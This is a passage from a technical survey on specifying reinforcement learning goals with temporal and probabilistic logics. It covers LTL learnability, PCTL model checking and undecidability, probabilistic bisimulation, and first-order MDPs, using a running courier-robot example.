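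Besides reward machines, the condition covers the variant of LTL whose operators expire at random and a scheme by Alper Bozkurt and colleagues that gives discounted rewards based on a formula's automaton. But Yang and colleagues had already noted that this scheme, like the one by Hahn and colleagues, needs settings that depend on the transition probabilities to ensure that the best policy under the rewards is also best for the formula. So the owner can be confident that the learner has nearly maximised the rewards without being confident that they match the formula.

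### Changing what the formula means

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds discounting into the logic by giving each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1. "Eventually office" scores λⁿ if the courier first arrives at step n. "Never broken" scores 1 − λⁿ if a break first occurs at step n, and 1 if none ever occurs. Joining two formulas with "and" gives the lower of their scores.

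These formulas have PAC guarantees, but they can differ greatly from the originals. A courier with a one in 1,000 risk of breaking on every step will eventually break with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability for "never broken" is 0, but its discounted score with λ = 0.9 is 0.99. Even a contradiction can have a best policy under discounting. No run satisfies "always stay in the hall, and eventually leave it", but with λ = 0.99 a courier gets the highest possible score, about 0.5, by leaving after 69 steps.

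If all the operators in the formula share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can translate it into a reward machine, so an optimal policy needs only finite memory. If the discount factors differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. They leave open whether any algorithm can compute an optimal policy in this case, even when the MDP is fully known.

Another option is to fix a horizon and evaluate the formula on a finite run. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes a program that marks each part of such a formula as true, false or open while the agent acts. "Eventually collect key A" stays open until the agent has the key. With a fixed horizon, whatever is still open at the end must be judged true or false. This makes learning possible, but some formulas with different meanings become equivalent. Alur and colleagues point out that "keep coming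 back to the office" and "eventually stay in the office for good" then both mean "be in the office at the last step". A courier that idles in the hall and enters the office just before the end satisfies both.

### Knowing something about the environment

An owner who wants to keep the usual meaning of the formula needs some prior knowledge of the building. One option is a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If that bound is 0.01, a door that can open has less than a 1% chance of sticking 459 times in a row, so after 459 failures the learner can reasonably treat it as a wall. Data alone can't establish such a bound, because the transitions that would violate it are the ones a learner is least likely to see.

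In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi instead assume a bound on how long a run takes to reveal its long-term behaviour. Under a fixed memoryless policy, the ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T enters a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves, and visits each of those states twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such T over all memoryless policies that pick one definite action in each state. With ε = 0.1, this time is about five steps for the courier with the stairs and the lift, but about 2.3 million for the two-door building when p is one in a million.

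Their algorithm works on the product of the environment and the automaton:

1. Assume that any action the agent has tried fewer than k times in a state leads straight to success.
2. Compute the best policy under this assumption and follow it for T steps.
3. Update the estimated probabilities, and repeat until the policy can't reach an insufficiently tried action within T steps.

The optimistic assumption in step 1 makes the agent explore. When the algorithm stops, its policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

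An owner who knows only a lower bound on the probabilities can calculate an upper limit for T, but the limit may be very loose. For the three-state courier, whose least likely transition has probability 0.1, the limit is about 18,000 steps instead of five.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, work out how many samples such goals require. Their courier might have to maximise the probability of serving a customer again and again forever, while keeping the probability of returning to its charger forever at 0.9 or more. The learner may sample any action in any state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Wagner and colleagues give matching upper and lower bounds for this problem, and compare them with the bounds for simpler goals:

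| Goal | Samples for each state and action | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Highest discounted reward | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | γ, which the owner chooses |
| Eventually reach a state | B/ε² | B, which depends on the building |
| Return to a state forever | 1/p + B/ε² | B and p, which depend on the building |

B is an upper bound on the expected time before a run enters the states it will keep revisiting, and p is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition inside an end component. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first figure by 1,000, but the owner can calculate this in advance.

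B alone isn't enough for the last goal. Suppose the courier can settle in a corridor where a customer lives behind a door that may never open. If the door opens with any probability above 0 and the courier can keep trying, the courier serves this customer infinitely often with probability 1. If the door can't open, the customer is never served. The courier settles in the corridor just as quickly in both cases, so B doesn't distinguish them. The learner only has to see the door open, not measure how often it does, which is why 1/p isn't divided by ε². With p = 0.001, B = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 100,000.

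The charger requirement also affects which policies can be optimal. In a simpler example, leaving the hall leads to the office or the cellar with equal probability, and the owner accepts at most a 10% risk of the cellar, so the courier should leave with a total probability of 0.2. A memoryless policy can't achieve this, because it either stays forever or leaves eventually with probability 1. The courier has to decide at random, once at the start, whether to leave, and keep to that decision.

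Palasamudram and colleagues object that quantities such as B and p are typically unknown, so they aim for convergence in the limit instead. Wagner and colleagues also offer this as a fallback, by rerunning their algorithm with more samples and a larger guess for B each time. Pranav Ashok and colleagues developed a third option for goals like F *office*, which is to stop after a set time and report how far from optimal the policy might be. In the worst case the reported error is 1, which guarantees nothing.

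### How learners do in practice

Recent benchmarks instead require a single policy to satisfy many formulas, including ones not used in training. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) has 19 variants of tasks involving letters on a grid, a robot among coloured zones, and a robot arm. A typical formula requires the robot to avoid green until it reaches blue or magenta, and then to avoid green until it reaches yellow.

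They compared five methods, which differ mainly in what the policy receives. In LTL2Action it receives the formula's syntax tree, in RAD-embeddings an encoded automaton, and in DeepLTL a sequence of subgoals. In GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL it receives one subgoal at a time. The first number in each cell is the success rate on formulas like those in training, and the second is the rate on new kinds of formulas:

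| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.58 / 0.04 | 0.37 / 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to automata and subgoal sequences unlike those in training. Several methods also got worse as the sequences grew from two subgoals to ten. On endless tasks, such as repeatedly visiting several letters while avoiding others, DeepLTL broke the safety condition in 37% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 3%. GenZ-LTL is the only one of the five methods that treats safety as a separate constraint during training. Its success rate was 69% when several robots had to cooperate, although its policy had been trained for a single robot.

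Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *JAXOLOTL*, rewrote six methods in a common framework and trained each one ten times in four environments. GenZ-LTL again succeeded in at least 99% of finite tasks in three of the environments. But it relies on a hand-written function that reduces the agent's observations to what it should reach and what it should avoid. Without this function, its success rate on the arm fell from 1.00 to 0.45. The function doesn't work in the fourth environment, a warehouse. The best method there was StructLTL, which gives the policy a sequence of logical conditions covering the whole task and had a success rate of 0.96.

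Working on one subgoal at a time also prevents an agent from planning ahead. In one test, the agent first chooses between two one-way conveyor belts. Both lead past the early subgoals, but only one leads to the last. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, which work this way, chose correctly half the time, while the methods that use the whole formula generally kept high success rates with up to 32 subgoals. The whole-formula methods have trouble when the environment contains many different facts. On the arm, StructLTL's results dropped sharply once there were more than nine facts, even though the test formulas stayed the same. No method in the benchmark could both plan ahead and handle many facts without hand-written preprocessing.

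The scores depend heavily on the setup. DeepLTL succeeded on the arm at least 95% of the time in SpecRLBench but only 51% in Jaxolotl, which uses its own version of the arm and its own list of tasks.

High scores are compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for every environment but not success in particular ones. These test environments were not built around very rare transitions that decide the outcome, and the learners train for millions of steps. The benchmarks also change the goal by limiting the length of episodes. In SpecRLBench, an episode lasts at most 75 steps on the letter grid and at most 1,000 among the zones, so "eventually" means "within 75 steps" or "within 1,000 steps", which is finitary. For endless tasks, both benchmarks count how often the agent passes an accepting point of the automaton during an episode of limited length, so a failure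 just after the episode ends does not affect the score.

Many owners only need the courier to arrive by a deadline, and then even the two-door building barely weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 steps and a p of one in a million, the best policy reaches the office with probability 0.001, so choosing the wrong door lowers the chance of success by at most 0.001. The theorem matters more to an owner who will run the courier for much longer than any test. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance per step occurs in about one in 1,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps, but has a 95% chance of occurring within three million steps.

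## Whether a probabilistic temporal logic can replace a Markov model

An LTL formula contains no probabilities, so the courier's owner needs an MDP to supply them when ranking policies by a formula. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced, includes probabilities in the formula. With such formulas, perhaps an agent could reason without a Markov model.

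A PCTL formula is true or false of a state, not of a run as in LTL. PCTL formulas are built from facts using "not", "and", "or" and a probability operator. P≥r(ψ) is true of a state if runs from that state satisfy ψ with probability at least r. The condition ψ can be X φ, φ U φ′, or φ U φ′ with a limit on the number of steps. F and G are abbreviations as before, and the probability operator can also use other comparisons, such as "less than r" or "exactly r".

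The simplest models for PCTL are Markov chains. A Markov chain is what remains of an MDP once a policy has fixed every choice. These formulas describe the courier in the hall:

| Formula | Always stairs | Always lift |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.9(X *office*) | true | false |
| P≥0.95(F *office*) | false | true |
| P≥1(G P≥0.9(F *office*)) | false | true |

The last formula means that the courier is certain to always have at least a 90% chance of reaching the office. A courier on the stairs fails this condition because it may break, which would reduce its chance to 0. LTL can't express the condition, which concerns the futures open to the courier along the way.

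Whether PCTL can replace a Markov model depends on what the model is for:

| Task | Can PCTL do it? |
|---|---|
| Tell apart any two states that behave differently | yes for Markov chains, not always when the model contains choices |
| Check a formula against a known model | yes, in polynomial time |
| Find a policy that makes a formula true | no algorithm works for all formulas |
| Derive everything that follows from a formula, without a model | no proof system is complete |

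### When two states behave alike

Suppose the building has an east office and a west office. Both are labelled *office*, and the lift reaches each with probability 0.25. If it doesn't matter which office the courier enters, one can merge them into a single office that the lift reaches with probability 0.5.

Probabilistic bisimulation makes this precise. It is a relation that sorts states into classes, such that any two states s and t in the same class have the same labels and satisfy

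$$P(C \mid s, a) = P(C \mid t, a)$$

for every action a and every class C. The probabilities of entering a class must match, but those of entering its individual members may differ. Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation puts them in the same class. Merging bisimilar states gives a smaller model in which the same PCTL formulas are true. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, note that this can speed up checking significantly.

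Kim Larsen and Arne Skou found a small logic in which two states satisfy the same formulas if and only if they are bisimilar. The logic has "true", "not", "and", and an operator ⟨a⟩ₚ for each action a and probability p. The formula ⟨a⟩ₚ φ is true of a state if action a leads to a state satisfying φ with probability at least p. Bernardo and Miculan (2016) state the theorem in *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems*. The theorem holds for models where each action in a state has a single probability distribution over next states, as in an MDP.

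Panangaden (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation*, points out that Larsen and Skou assumed countably many discrete states and a limit on how many outcomes a transition can have. Desharnais, Edalat and Panangaden (1998), in *A Logical Characterization of Bisimulation for Labeled Markov Processes*, extended their result to continuous states and showed that the logic doesn't need negation. This is surprising because dropping negation makes the corresponding logic weaker in models without probabilities.

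The courier's stairs show why lower bounds are enough. If someone makes the stairs more dangerous, the probability of *office* falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and that of *broken* rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The formula ⟨stairs⟩₀.₉ *office* is true only of the old hall, and ⟨stairs⟩₀.₂ *broken* only of the new one. Since probabilities add up to 1, when one outcome becomes less likely, another must become more likely. Bernardo and Miculan prove that "or" can even replace "and", and the logic still doesn't need "not".

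For the same reason, two lower bounds describe the original stairs completely:

⟨stairs⟩₀.₉ *office* ∧ ⟨stairs⟩₀.₁ *broken*

Neither probability can be higher than its bound, because the other would then fall below its own. So the logic can describe the courier's transitions exactly, but the formula contains the same numbers as the transition table. The formula also leaves out rewards and the discount factor, unless the modeller adds labels for them.

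Bisimilarity requires probabilities to match exactly, so if one hall's stairs succeed with probability 0.9 and another's with 0.9001, the halls are not bisimilar, even if the difference hardly matters to the courier. Spork and colleagues compare several relations that allow a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, 0.90 matches 0.91 and 0.91 matches 0.92, but 0.90 doesn't match 0.92, so such a relation doesn't automatically sort states into classes. If it is forced to do so, then under one of the definitions they study it can even separate two chains that are exactly bisimilar.

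### A choice that PCTL misses

On Markov chains, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*, show that this fails once the model contains choices. In their example, two states lead to the same three places. In the courier's terms, there are two halls. The courier can take action A or B in either hall, and it can also take action C in the second:

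| Action | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C (second hall only) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In a model with choices, Song and colleagues count P≥r(ψ) as true if the bound holds under every policy, so only the highest and lowest probabilities matter. For any set of rooms, the probability under C is always within the range set by A and B. Room 1, for example, has probability 0.4 under C, between 0.3 and 0.5. So C doesn't change the highest or lowest probability for any set, and the two halls satisfy the same PCTL formulas.

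The halls are still not bisimilar, even if the courier may choose at random between A and B. The courier would have to choose A half the time to match C's probability for room 1, but every time to match C's probability for room 2.

This difference can affect what the courier should do. Suppose the rooms give rewards of 3, 0 and 2. Actions A and B then each have an expected reward of 1.7, and C has an expected reward of 1.8. The second hall is therefore worth more than the first, although no PCTL formula distinguishes them. PCTL tests the probability of one set of outcomes at a time, whereas an expected reward weighs all the outcomes together.

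PCTL*, a richer logic, lets a formula combine several temporal conditions before attaching a probability. It can't distinguish these two halls either, but it can distinguish similar ones. Song and colleagues change the example so that the courier stays in room 1 with probability 0.6 and in room 3 with probability 0.5, and otherwise moves to a fourth room, as it always does from room 2. The probability of being in room 1 or room 3 at both of the next two steps is then 0.38 under A, 0.35 under B and 0.39 under C. A PCTL* formula with a limit of 0.38 is therefore true of the first hall and false of the second, but PCTL still can't distinguish them. The probabilities of staying have the same role here as the rewards did above.

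The example doesn't contradict Larsen and Skou's theorem, because their logic includes action names and PCTL doesn't. A formula in their logic about action C distinguishes the halls. For models without named actions, Song and colleagues define weaker forms of bisimulation that match PCTL and PCTL* exactly. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti do the same for Larsen and Skou's logic in *Revisiting Bisimilarity and its Modal Logic for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*.

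### Checking a formula against a known model

Probabilistic model checking starts from a complete model and determines whether a formula is true of it. *PCTL Model Checking of Markov Chains* (Fecher, Huth and colleagues) gives a typical engineering example, the property that a group of devices elects a leader with probability at least 0.999. For models with choices, *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus* (Mio and Simpson, 2013) uses two versions of the probability operator, one for the best policy and one for the worst.

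Suppose the owner wants to know whether some policy gets the courier from the hall to the office with probability at least 0.95. The best probability x satisfies

$$x = \max(0.9,\ 0.5 + 0.5x)$$

where 0.9 comes from the stairs and 0.5 + 0.5x from the lift. A program can start with x = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. This gives 0.9, 0.95, 0.975, 0.9875 and so on, approaching 1, so the answer is yes.

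This is the Bellman equation without discounting, and the procedure is value iteration. The k-th number is the best probability of arriving within k moves, so the same calculation checks formulas with deadlines. For the worst policy, the program replaces "max" with "min" and gets 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9 from there on, so the courier reaches the office with probability at least 0.9 under any policy.

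If an equation has several solutions, as it does for the broken courier, the program needs the least one. Starting from 0 finds it, because this method counts only arrivals within some number of steps.

Repeated application never reaches exactly 1, so it can't confirm the formula "with probability 1". Linear programming can, because it finds the smallest x that is at least 0.9 and at least 0.5 + 0.5x, which is 1. For a nested formula, a model checker evaluates the innermost part first, marks the states where it is true, and treats the mark as a new fact. The whole check takes time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the formula, whereas planning for an LTL goal can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

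Model checking works well, but it doesn't replace the Markov model. PCTL is only the language for asking questions about the model, and every number in the calculation comes from the courier's transition table.

### Logics whose formulas have numerical values

PCTL gives yes-or-no answers about probabilities, so it has no formula for a discounted return such as 0.952. Quantitative logics give each formula a value from 0 to 1 in every state. In the main version, "or" (⊔) takes the higher of two values and "and" (⊓) takes the lower. ◇φ is the expected value of φ at the next step under the best action. Finally, μX finds the least solution of an equation in X. The best probability of staying safe until reaching a goal is then

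$$\mu X.\,\bigl(\textit{goal} \sqcup (\textit{safe} \sqcap \Diamond X)\bigr)$$

For the courier, with *office* as the goal and no safety condition, this is the equation solved above.

Mio and Simpson extend this logic with multiplication by a constant and a sum that stops at 1, written x ⊕ y = min(x + y, 1). Their definitions are enough to express discounted rewards. If r is the reward for being in a state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula is

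$$\mu X.\,\bigl((1-\gamma)\,r \oplus \gamma\,\Diamond X\bigr)$$

This is the discounted Bellman equation, with every value multiplied by 1 − γ so that none exceeds 1. If the courier receives a reward of 1 for each step in the office and γ = 0.95, the office has value 1 and the hall about 0.905. The hall's value is 0.95 times the earlier value of 0.952 because the reward now comes one step later.

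The version without these additions can calculate a probability but can't test whether it exceeds a threshold, so it can't express PCTL. The new sum, ⊕, makes this test possible. The formula μX.(X ⊕ φ) starts at 0 and keeps adding the value of φ. The total reaches 1 whenever φ is above 0 (after ten steps if φ is 0.1) and otherwise stays at 0. To test whether a probability exceeds 0.9, one first subtracts 0.9 using another of the added operators, then applies the same formula.

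This logic can therefore express both PCTL formulas and discounted values. But Mio and Simpson (2015), in *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus*, the longer version of their paper, call the complexity of their algorithms "abysmal" and present the logic as a conceptual framework, not a practical tool. Engineers more often add separate operators to PCTL. *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, 2014), a tutorial on a widely used model checker, covers costs and rewards as well as PCTL. Kučera and Stražovský, in *Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, add long-run averages. One of their examples requires that at least 98% of runs spend no more than 3% of their time in dangerous states.

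### Finding a policy for a PCTL goal

When a model checker evaluates a formula on an MDP, it may consider a different policy for each part of the formula. In the courier's hall, some policy reaches the office with probability 1, and some policy breaks the courier with probability at least 0.1. The first uses the lift and the second uses the stairs, and no single policy satisfies both conditions. An owner who wants to use a PCTL formula as a goal needs one policy that makes the whole formula true, and finding it is a much harder problem.

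Suppose the goal is to reach the office with probability exactly 0.95. Always taking the lift gives 1 and always taking the stairs gives 0.9, so no deterministic memoryless policy works. A policy with memory can reach 0.95 by trying the lift once and taking the stairs if it fails. A memoryless policy that randomly chooses the stairs with probability 1/3 at each attempt also gives 0.95.

Now suppose the probability must be exactly 0.95 whenever the courier is in the hall. The random policy still succeeds, but the policy with memory fails because its probability drops to 0.9 after one failed ride. A PCTL goal can impose conditions on what the policy will do after each possible history, while an LTL goal depends only on the completed run.

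Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, study how hard such policies are to find. This table combines their results with earlier ones they cite:

| Permitted policies | Does a policy exist that makes the formula true? |
|---|---|
| memoryless, one definite action in each state | NP-complete |
| memoryless, possibly random | decidable with a polynomial amount of computer memory |
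| any finite memory | undecidable |
| unlimited memory | highly undecidable |

"Highly undecidable" means that the problem can't be solved even with the halting oracle that Slepnev's proof-based agent uses. A stronger oracle that decides whether programs using the first oracle halt would not be enough either, and neither would any oracle built by repeating this step a finite number of times.

Brázdil and colleagues prove this by making the policy simulate a Minsky machine, a simple computer that stores whole numbers in counters. They write a formula that some policy can satisfy if and only if the machine has a computation that returns to a certain instruction infinitely often. The formula needs only four kinds of statement: that something eventually happens with probability 1, with probability above 0, or with probability exactly 5/8, and that something always holds with probability 1. Any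 other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 5/8.

*Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* shows that the problem of whether a suitable policy exists becomes decidable when formulas use only the probabilities 0 and 1. It is then EXPTIME-complete, so solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. If a suitable policy exists, there is always one whose memory is little more than a single counter. The counter may have to grow without limit, whereas finite memory is always enough for an LTL goal.

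Despite these results, an owner can sometimes find a policy that meets a PCTL goal by searching only memoryless policies or policies with a fixed amount of memory. If the search fails, a policy with more memory might still work, but no algorithm can always tell whether one exists.

### Reasoning without a model

An agent that replaced its Markov model with formulas would have to derive what it needs from them. For example, it can infer P≥0.9(F *office*) from P≥0.9(X *office*). Such an inference is correct exactly when the implication from its premise to its conclusion is valid, meaning true in every state of every Markov chain. A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some state of at least one chain, so a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

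For temporal logics without probabilities, computer scientists can answer both questions with an algorithm, partly because a satisfiable formula always has a model of limited size. PCTL has no such limit. Křetínský and Rotar (2018), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, discuss a formula that is true only in infinite models. With *broken* as its fact, it is

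P>0(G(¬*broken* ∧ P>0(F *broken*)))

In a finite chain, the courier cannot have a chance of staying intact forever if it can always still break later. If breaking remains possible from every state, the courier has at least some fixed chance of breaking within a fixed number of steps, and facing that chance forever means it breaks with probability 1. An infinite chain allows both conditions if the stairs become safer after each climb. If the risk of breaking is 1/4 on the first climb, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the courier stays intact forever with probability 1/2.

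If models must be finite, a program can confirm that a satisfiable formula is satisfiable by checking all chains with one state, then all with two, and so on. For a given number of states, the question reduces to equations and inequalities in real numbers, which an algorithm can solve. The program could also reject unsatisfiable formulas if it had a limit on how many states it needed to check.

In *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, Chodil and Kučera (2024) prove that no algorithm can determine this stopping point for every formula. They too simulate a Minsky machine, but they store its counters in probabilities. With one choice of their constants, a state represents 0 if a certain fact holds in the next state with probability 0.5. Adding 1 replaces the probability v with (3/16)/(1 − v), so 1, 2 and 3 are stored as 0.375, 0.3 and about 0.268. The probabilities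 keep falling towards 0.25 without reaching it, so each number has its own code. A second probability helps rule out models that break these rules.

For any counter machine, one can write a PCTL formula that always has a model, but has a finite one only if the machine's counters stay within some limit. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether they do, so no algorithm can determine for every PCTL formula whether it has a finite model.

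This construction doesn't settle the question for models of any size, because the formula is satisfiable in either case. Chodil and Kučera (2025) settled the question, which had been open for about 30 years, in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable*. Their formula has a model if and only if the machine has a computation that returns to certain instructions infinitely often. The result holds even for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G.

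The difficulty was that PCTL formulas constrain averages. Suppose a state is meant to lead to one that represents the number 2. If several other states replaced the second state and their probabilities averaged to the right value, the formula would remain true, but the simulation would fail because none of them represents 2. Chodil and Kučera solve this by representing each number as a pair of probabilities, which is a point in the plane, and making these points the corners of a convex shape. They then add conditions that keep all the relevant states within the shape. A corner is never an average of other points in the shape, so no such replacement is possible.

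PCTL has no sound and complete proof system. If it had one, a program could go through all proofs in order and eventually confirm every valid formula, without ever confirming an invalid one, but PCTL validity is too hard for any program to do this. The same argument rules out a system that proves exactly the formulas true in all finite chains.

This limit applies to reasoning from incomplete descriptions. PCTL can describe a finite Markov chain completely by stating, for each kind of state, the exact probability of every next state. A formula then follows from the description if and only if it is true in that chain, which a model checker can determine in polynomial time. But such a description is the Markov model in another notation. If the owner leaves some of the probabilities open, the agent can still use correct rules of inference, but there will be some consequences it can't derive.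 Proof-based agents likewise use Peano arithmetic even though it is incomplete.

### Weaker logics with complete proofs

Restricting the formulas can make complete reasoning possible again. When PCTL formulas can use only the probabilities 0 and 1, satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, and complete proof systems have existed since the 1980s. But this version, like a list of possible results without probabilities, can't express how dangerous the stairs are.

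Another option is to keep all probabilities but limit every formula to a fixed number of steps. Any satisfiable formula of this kind has a model of limited size, so an algorithm can find one. The same restriction on LTL formulas makes PAC guarantees possible. Křetínský and Rotar found decidable cases without a limit on steps. For example, if a satisfiable formula starts with "always with probability 1", uses "eventually" with any probability, and contains no "or", it has a model with no more states than the formula has symbols.

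One-step logics like Larsen and Skou's can state exact probabilities without an operator for "eventually". *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* gives a complete proof system for a closely related logic, so every valid formula has a proof. However, some conclusions follow only from infinitely many premises, and a proof can use only finitely many. For example, if taking the stairs succeeds with probability at least 0.89, 0.899, 0.8999 and so on, it succeeds with probability at least 0.9, but no finite selection of these premises implies that conclusion. The thesis shows that this problem remains even if formulas may use only a finite set of probabilities.

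In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo leave out time. Their logic describes a single set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and can express statements such as "the probability of E is less than 1/3" or "E is at least twice as likely as F". They give a complete set of axioms and prove that satisfiability is NP-complete, no harder than for propositional logic without probabilities. Halpern and Pucella (2002) call this complexity result somewhat surprising. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ worlds, but a satisfiable formula always has a model in which only a few of them have nonzero probability.

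The courier could use this logic to reason about one trip. If it must end up either in the office or broken, and breaks with probability at most 0.1, it can prove that it reaches the office with probability at least 0.9. Repeated trips are harder to describe because the basic logic only adds probabilities and multiplies them by constants. It has no general rule for multiplying one unknown probability by another. If each of two lift rides works with probability 0.5, independently of the other, both work with probability 0.25, but the modeller has to supply the 0.25 as a separate premise.

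## Writing a Markov decision process in first-order logic

A complete logical description of a Markov model contains the same numbers as the transition table, but it doesn't have to repeat them for every state. If loading any box onto any truck works nine times in ten, one sentence can replace a huge number of table entries. First-order logic allows such sentences because its formulas can refer to objects and relations and can begin with "for every" or "there is". Once the modeller lists the objects, the description defines a specific MDP, with its states, actions, probabilities and rewards. One description therefore covers infinitely many MDPs, one for each list of objects.

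### Describing what actions change

The usual language for such descriptions is the situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963. Sanner and Boutilier (2008), in *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs*, explain it with boxes, trucks and cities. It has three ingredients:

- An action is a term such as load(b, t), "load box b onto truck t".
- A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s.
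- A fluent is a relation that can change from one situation to the next, such as On(b, t, s), "box b is on truck t in situation s".

Axioms for what an action changes are easy to write. For example, loading a box puts it on the truck if both are in the same city. But this axiom doesn't imply that the other boxes stay where they are, or that the truck stays in its city. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating compactly everything an action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 50 fluents, a modeller might need close to 1,000 extra axioms, one for nearly every action-fluent pair.

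Raymond Reiter's solution from 1991 uses one successor-state axiom for each fluent F:

$$F(\textit{do}(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; F^{+}(a,s) \,\lor\, \bigl(F(s) \land \lnot F^{-}(a,s)\bigr)$$

F⁺ lists every way in which an action can make the fluent true, and F⁻ lists every way in which an action can make it false. A box is on a truck after an action if the action loaded it there, or if it was already on the truck and the action didn't unload it. The 50 fluents now need only 50 such axioms. The solution works only if the modeller has listed every effect, because the axiom implies that a fluent keeps its value unless a listed effect changes it.

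An agent can also use these axioms to reason backwards, which is called regression. It works out what must be true before an action for a fluent to be true after it by replacing the fluent with the right-hand side of its axiom. For example, "some box is in Paris after the agent unloads b from t" becomes "some box is already in Paris, or b is on t and t is in Paris".

### Chance as a choice by nature

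A successor-state axiom requires every action to have one definite result. To keep these axioms when results depend on chance, a modeller can split each random action into several deterministic ones and let "nature" choose among them. When the agent tries to unload a box, nature chooses "unload successfully" with probability 0.9 or "fail to unload", which changes nothing, with probability 0.1. The axioms mention only nature's actions, and the probabilities are listed separately. *Delivery Robot in Prolog*, a program for an office robot, uses the same method. When the robot sets out for a place, nature chooses whether it arrives or gets lost.

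The probabilities may depend on the situation. In one of Sanner and Boutilier's examples, a truck always reaches its destination unless it is carrying a box of volatile material, in which case it arrives with probability 0.9. But the number of nature's choices must be fixed in advance. If each box may fall off a truck independently of the others, n boxes have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so no finite list of choices can cover every n.

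### One backup for any number of boxes

*Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price, 2001) showed how to do value iteration on formulas instead of states. Sanner and Boutilier work through an example in which the agent receives a reward of 10 at every step when some box is in Paris. Loading and unloading each succeed with probability 0.9, driving always succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

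The first guess for the value is the reward itself, which is 10 if some box is in Paris and 0 otherwise. One application of the Bellman equation, called a backup, improves this guess. For the action of unloading box b from truck t, it works as follows:

1. Regress "some box is in Paris" through each of nature's choices. If unloading succeeds, the condition beforehand is "some box is already in Paris, or b is on t and t is in Paris". If it fails, the condition is "some box is already in Paris".
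2. Calculate the value of each case. If a box is already in Paris, the value is 10 + 0.9 · 10 = 19, whether or not unloading succeeds. If none is, but b is on t in Paris, the value is 0.9 · 0.9 · 10 = 8.1. Otherwise it is 0.
3. Replace the particular box and truck with "some box" and "some truck", because the agent may choose which box to unload. The second case becomes "some box is on a truck in Paris".
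4. Do the same for loading, driving and doing nothing, and give each situation the highest value that any action offers.

Repeating the backup produces this table, where the first row that fits the situation applies:

| Situation | Best action | One backup | Two backups | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some box is in Paris | do nothing | 19 | 27.1 | 100 |
| Some box is on a truck in Paris | unload it | 8.1 | 16.1 | 89.0 |
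| Some box is on a truck elsewhere | drive to Paris | 0 | 7.3 | 80.1 |
| Some box and some truck are in the same city | load the box | 0 | 0 | 71.3 |
| Some box and some truck are in different cities | drive to the box | 0 | 0 | 64.2 |
| Anything else | do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actions are those for the limit. The values follow from the equations, and a few differ slightly from those Sanner and Boutilier print.

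The table is the same for three boxes and for three million, but a list of the states grows rapidly with the number of boxes. Three boxes, two trucks and three cities give 21 facts about what is where, and so over two million combinations of true and false. Most of these are impossible because, for example, they put a box in two cities at once or nowhere. Only 1,125 combinations have every box and truck in exactly one place. With ten boxes, that number rises to about 88 million.

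The method can merge so many states because the reward doesn't depend on which box reaches Paris. It merges more states than probabilistic bisimulation does, since two states only need the same value and the same best action to be merged. If value iteration stops early, the usual bound on its error holds for any set of objects, even an infinite one.

### Where the formulas multiply

Each backup combines functions defined by cases. If one function has m cases and another has n, their sum can have m · n cases. Choosing the highest value also makes the formulas longer, because each case needs a condition that no case with a higher value applies.

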